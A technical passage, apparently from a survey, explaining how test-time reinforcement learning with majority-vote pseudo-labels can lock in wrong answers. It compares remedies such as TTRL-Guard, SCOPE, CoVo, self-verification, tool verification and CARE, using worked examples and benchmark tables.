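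The correct answer can therefore remain common enough to count toward pass@k and be found by a later selector, while the majority vote (maj@k) stays wrong. In the MATH-500 runs, the leading answer kept an average share of 56 to 67 percent when the bonus was just above the threshold. Larger bonuses lowered both this share and pass@1.

The proof covers the average update on a single problem. Lucky votes and updates from other problems can still change the order. Exploration gives such changes more time to happen, but it doesn't make them favour the correct answer.

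A method can favour the correct answer only if it uses information that distinguishes one answer from another. DARE uses token entropy, and TTRL-CoCoV uses the model's own checks on uncertain problems. Both signals come from the model that produced the wrong majority answer, so they help only where its confidence or checking is more reliable than its majority vote. Otherwise, the information has to come from outside the model.

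## What can correct a wrong majority?

Exploration can keep a correct minority answer available, but favoring it over the majority answer requires other evidence about which is right. The easiest evidence to get comes from the model itself, such as its confidence or its judgement of its own work. Running code or obtaining known answers takes more resources but depends less on the model that made the mistake.

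### Slowing down contested votes

TTRL-Guard, the method of Lin and colleagues, adds the least information. It still takes its labels from vote counts, but it also records how each problem's votes change over time. It adds three rules to TTRL:

- While a problem's majority answer keeps changing, the method makes smaller updates on that problem.
- During the same period, it gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes.
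- If one answer now dominates a problem that used to have competing answers, the method randomly skips some of that problem's updates.

The first rule's reduction has to apply to the update, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would cancel a uniform reduction in them. Lin and colleagues define the reduction as a weight on the reward, but they also multiply each problem's loss by it, which makes the update smaller.

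The second rule mostly slows the loss of a minority answer. In the earlier group of eight, four responses end in 12, three in the correct answer 15 and one in 9, so 15 qualifies for the small reward. TTRL-Guard blends two updates, one rewarding the majority answer and one rewarding qualifying minority answers. If both use GRPO's advantages, the responses ending in 15 get an advantage of −1 from the majority update and +1.29 from the minority update. They lose probability unless the minority update's weight is above 0.44.

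The third rule applies whether the dominant answer is right or wrong.

Lin and colleagues compared TTRL-Guard with two other methods in the same setup. SCOPE weights votes by confidence, and CoVerRL trains a generator and a verifier together. The table shows average pass@1 over four mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Before training | TTRL | CoVerRL | SCOPE | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
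| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3 | 24.1 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 59.7 |

TTRL-Guard scored 2 to 5 points higher than TTRL. Its largest gain for the 7-billion-parameter model was on AIME 2025, from 15.6 to 24.1 percent, a difference of two or three problems out of 30. For the Llama model, it reduced the share of problems that degraded during training from 60.2 to 28.0 percent. Even so, the model learned only about 3 new problems for every 100 that degraded. The method therefore seems to protect correct answers much more than it corrects wrong ones, as one would expect from rules based on vote counts.

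TTRL-Guard needs no labels and little computation, but it has about ten thresholds and weights to set. Training must also repeat the same problems many times, because the flip rate compares successive votes on one problem. The method therefore suits a small test set better than a single pass through a large collection.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes SCRL, a stricter filter that rewards the majority answer only when agreement is strong, and penalises an answer only when it is both rare and uncertain. In the example, a strict enough filter would not reward 12, and would probably not penalise 15. The filter avoids reinforcing weak majorities, but the model learns less from problems with scattered answers. A wrong answer that wins by a wide margin is still rewarded. The paper reports better results than its baselines, but offers no theory of when the filter should outperform ordinary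 voting.

### Weighting votes by confidence

SCOPE can change which answer wins. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, replace the count with a weighted vote:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{G}C_i\,\mathbb{1}[a_i=a]$$

Here $C_i$ is the confidence of response $i$. At each token, SCOPE averages the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and reverses the sign. The result is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the others then have very low log-probabilities. SCOPE averages these values within each reasoning step, treating a blank line as the end of a step, and then averages over the steps.

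Averaging confidence by step prevents long, easy passages from outweighing a short, doubtful one. For example, if a response has one step of 10 tokens with confidence 1 and another of 190 tokens with confidence 3, the average over tokens is 2.9, while the average over steps is 2.0.

In the example, 15 wins the weighted vote if its three responses are on average more than a third more confident than the four ending in 12. With average confidences of 2.2 and 1.5, the totals are 6.6 for 15 and 6.0 for 12. As with DARE, swapping the confidences would favour the wrong answer.

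SCOPE also divides the responses into subgroups and holds a separate vote for each. Every vote uses a new random sample from the whole group, drawn with replacement, so a close runner-up wins some of the votes. A response earns 1 if its answer wins its subgroup's vote. If all the responses are equally confident and each sample contains eight responses, the answer 12 wins about 63 percent of the votes, 15 wins 34 percent and 9 wins 3 percent. A response ending in 15 then earns 0.34 on average instead of 0, but the average for the whole group is 0.45, so 15 still loses probability. Without the confidence weights, subgroups therefore reduce the majority answer's advantage but don't remove it.

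SCOPE often improves on TTRL, but not reliably. Averaged over four benchmarks, it outscored TTRL by 4.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 2.1 for Qwen3-1.7B, 1.8 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 4.0 for Qwen3-8B. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, it gained 5.5 points for one model and 1.9 for another but lost 0.3 for the third.

Wang and colleagues also tested the two parts separately. These are the AIME 2024 scores, in percent:

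| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 16.5 | 47.1 |
| Confidence weights only | 16.7 | 47.9 |
| Subgroups only | 20.4 | 47.7 |
| Both | 22.5 | 52.7 |

For the smaller model, a confidence-weighted vote with one label for the whole group raised the accuracy of the pseudo-labels from 25.4 to 29.6 percent. But the weights alone hardly changed the AIME score. With both parts, pseudo-label accuracy reached 30.7 percent, so more than two thirds of the labels were still wrong. The gain therefore can't come only from corrected labels, and the softer reward probably contributes. (With 30 problems, even the largest difference in the table is about two problems.)

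SCOPE adds about 10 percent to the computation and needs no labels. Its step-level confidence depends on the model separating its reasoning steps with blank lines.

### Whether the reasoning leads to its own answer

CoVo uses the reasoning in each response as evidence. After every step, it calculates the probability the model gives to each candidate answer from the group. Zhang, Yao and colleagues found that in correct responses, the final answer usually becomes the most probable candidate early and stays that way, while in incorrect responses the most probable candidate keeps changing for longer.

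The method computes two numbers from this. Consistency is the fraction of pauses at which the response's own answer is the most probable candidate. Volatility measures how late in the response another candidate was last ahead. Suppose a response has five pauses, numbered 0 to 4, and another candidate is ahead at pauses 0 and 2. Its consistency is 3/5 and its volatility is 2/5.

CoVo then treats each response as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. All $n$ responses with the same final answer share one reward, the length of their average arrow:

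$$r=\frac{1}{n}\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Con}_i\,\big(\cos \text{Vol}_i,\ \sin \text{Vol}_i\big)\right\|$$

Dividing by $n$ means extra votes don't raise the reward, so a rare answer can earn more than the majority answer. A second reward favours less predictable steps to keep the responses varied.

Volatility has little effect in this formula, so most of the signal comes from consistency. If an answer has only one response, the length of its arrow equals its consistency, whatever its volatility. If it has several, the average arrow is shortened only when their angles differ, and by at most 12 percent, because the angles lie between 0 and 1 radian.

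A model that would answer 0 at every pause, whatever the problem, is also perfectly consistent. CoVo could therefore reward this constant answer, which its developers give as an example of how a model can exploit majority voting.

CoVo's measured gains over TTRL are small. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 0.1 to 0.4 points higher with CoVo than with TTRL on six of seven benchmarks. On the seventh, AMC, it scored 2.5 points higher, which is one problem out of 40. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained between 0 and 0.8 points. Differences this small could easily be chance. CoVo also needs extra computation, because the model must score every candidate answer at every pause. A response with 10 pauses and 5 candidates needs 50 scores.

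### Can a model usefully check its own work?

Confidence and consistency are by-products of writing solutions, but a model can also read its finished solutions and judge them. Wu, Tan and colleagues use this approach in SR-TTRL, a method described in *Beyond Majority Voting* (not the SCOPE paper, which has the same main title). SR-TTRL selects one response for each distinct final answer and summarises it. The model then compares the summaries and picks the most plausible one, and its answer becomes the pseudo-label.

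In the example, 12, 15 and 9 would each have one candidate, so 12 would no longer benefit from having the most votes. Wu, Tan and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B rose from 29.1 to 55.8 percent on AIME 2024, 9.1 points more than with TTRL. This is the largest reported gain over TTRL for an 8-billion-parameter model among the methods in this section, but it amounts to about three problems. Each vote also takes more computation, because the model has to write a summary of each candidate and then a comparison.

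A check adds information only if the model approves correct answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose each response's vote is weighted by how often the model approves its answer. In the example, 15 wins only if its approval rate is more than a third higher than that of 12. If the model misread the problem when it produced 12, it may misread it again when checking and approve 12 more often than 15. Repeating the check would then make the model more certain of the wrong answer.

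For the same reason, a checker's overall accuracy can mislead. Suppose the majority answer is wrong on 30 of 100 problems, and the checker approves all 70 correct majorities but also 20 of the 30 wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 80 percent of the time, but it catches only a third of the wrong majorities. To show that checking helps, an experiment needs to measure accuracy separately on problems where the majority is wrong.

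Training the checker doesn't guarantee a large improvement. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, CoVerRL scored 3.5 points higher than TTRL with the Llama model, but only 1.0 and 0.4 points higher with the two Qwen models.

The case for checking is stronger when checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tested self-verification on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5, 7 and 8 can make 48 as 8 × 3 × (7 − 5). Four different numbers can be combined using the four basic operations and brackets in 7,680 ways, although many are equivalent, while checking a proposed solution takes three short calculations. A model that often fails to find a solution may therefore still recognise one reliably.

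He and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence that self-verification kept improving the model without the collapse they saw with intrinsic rewards. The model also has to follow the instruction to check a solution instead of approving whatever it reads, so the result can depend on the prompt's wording and on earlier instruction tuning. A base model that hasn't learned to follow such instructions may produce a poor reward even when the check is easy.

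They classify self-verification as an external reward because it relies on the difference in difficulty between solving and checking. But the model still does the judging, and training can change how it judges as well as how it solves. If the model tends to approve a certain style of solution, training will make that style more common whether or not the solutions are right. Yang, Fu and colleagues similarly warn in their survey that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

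Countdown is also an unusually favourable test. The final answer to a competition problem, by contrast, is often just a number, and the only way to check it may be to solve the problem again. The mistakes that produced the wrong majority are then likely to recur.

### Running the reasoning as code

A program can do part of the checking, and it isn't prone to the model's arithmetic mistakes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a verifier, which turns the reasoning in each response into a short Python program. A code interpreter runs the program, and the verifier uses the output to judge whether the response is valid. Responses that pass get more weight in the vote. If the three responses ending in 15 passed and counted double, while the four ending in 12 failed, 15 would win by six votes to four.

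Although the calculation runs independently of the model, the program may repeat an error in the model's reasoning. In the earlier problem of summing the numbers from 1 to 100, a response might pair the numbers but count 49 pairs instead of 50. A program that follows this reasoning multiplies 49 by 101 and confirms the wrong answer, 4949. A program that adds the numbers directly gets 5050. Tool verification therefore works best when the program tests the answer against the original problem instead of repeating the solution's steps.

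Checking answers with programs also takes more computation than a vote. With 64 responses, the verifier may have to write and run 64 programs for one problem at every step. The method suits numerical problems and puzzles with rules a program can test, but it is much harder to apply to a proof or an essay.

### Buying labels for a few problems

Known answers correct a wrong majority most directly. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first tested how much of the damage comes from wrong majorities. They trained three Qwen3 base models with known answers, with majority answers, and with majority answers only for problems where the majority was right. Training collapsed with all the majority answers, but removing the wrong ones stabilised it.

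This is strong evidence that training collapse depends on wrong pseudo-labels, although errors can largely cancel out in short runs. It doesn't show what starts the decline, because if a model began to give the same answer to every problem, that answer would usually be wrong, and the filter would remove most of the updates that reinforce it. The filter is useful only as a test, not as a remedy, because it needs the correct answer to every problem.

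A practical method has to choose which problems are worth labelling. Wang, Lu and colleagues measure this value by how much the correct answer would change the advantages:

$$s=\|A-\tilde A\|_2$$

Here $A$ contains the advantages computed from the known answer, and $\tilde A$ contains those computed from the majority answer. In the example, $s$ is 5.33. It would be 4.70 if only one of the eight responses were correct, 2.83 if none were, and 0 if the majority were right. The measure is therefore higher for problems on which the correct answer has many votes, but fewer than the majority answer.

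They also relate $s$ to the direction of the update. If the gradients of the $G$ responses are equally long and unrelated to each other, the cosine between the verified and majority updates for the problem is

$$\cos\theta=1-\frac{s^2}{2G}$$

In the example, the cosine between the majority update and the verified one is −0.77, so they point in mostly opposite directions. Real gradients are less regular, and the general result gives only an upper bound on the cosine.

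Calculating $s$ requires the correct answer, so their method, CARE, uses two small neural networks to estimate it before buying a label. The networks use information such as response lengths, the split of votes and the model's internal activations. CARE then sorts the problems in each batch into three sets:

1. It keeps the majority label for the problems where a network considers it most reliable, and reduces the update in proportion to any remaining doubt.
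2. Among the rest, it buys labels for the problems with the highest estimated $s$.
3. It discards the others.

Each purchased label also trains the two networks, so it helps CARE judge problems that remain unlabelled.

The models trained on problems from DAPO-17k, with labels for 20 percent of them. Average scores over six other mathematics benchmarks were, in percent:

| Model | Before training | TTRL | Random 20% labelled | CARE, 20% labelled | All labelled |
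|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

CARE closed between 55 and 88 percent of the gap between TTRL and full labelling. Labelling a random fifth of the problems and using majority answers for the rest was no better than TTRL. Training on only the labelled fifth worked better than also including the other problems with their majority answers.

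Much of CARE's advantage seems to come from discarding doubtful problems. A version that chose labels using the true value of $s$, but kept the majority labels for the remaining problems, scored lower than CARE on all three models. The choice of which problems to label still mattered, since replacing CARE's second network with a random choice also lowered the scores.

On the smallest model, CARE matched full labelling with labels for 40 percent of the problems. The two networks add little computation, and discarding problems reduced the computation needed for each training step. The main burden is obtaining the labels. Labelling a fifth of a collection of 17,000 problems requires 3,400 answers for each pass. In these experiments the answers already existed, but someone would have to solve any new problems, and no labels would be available for problems that nobody can yet solve.
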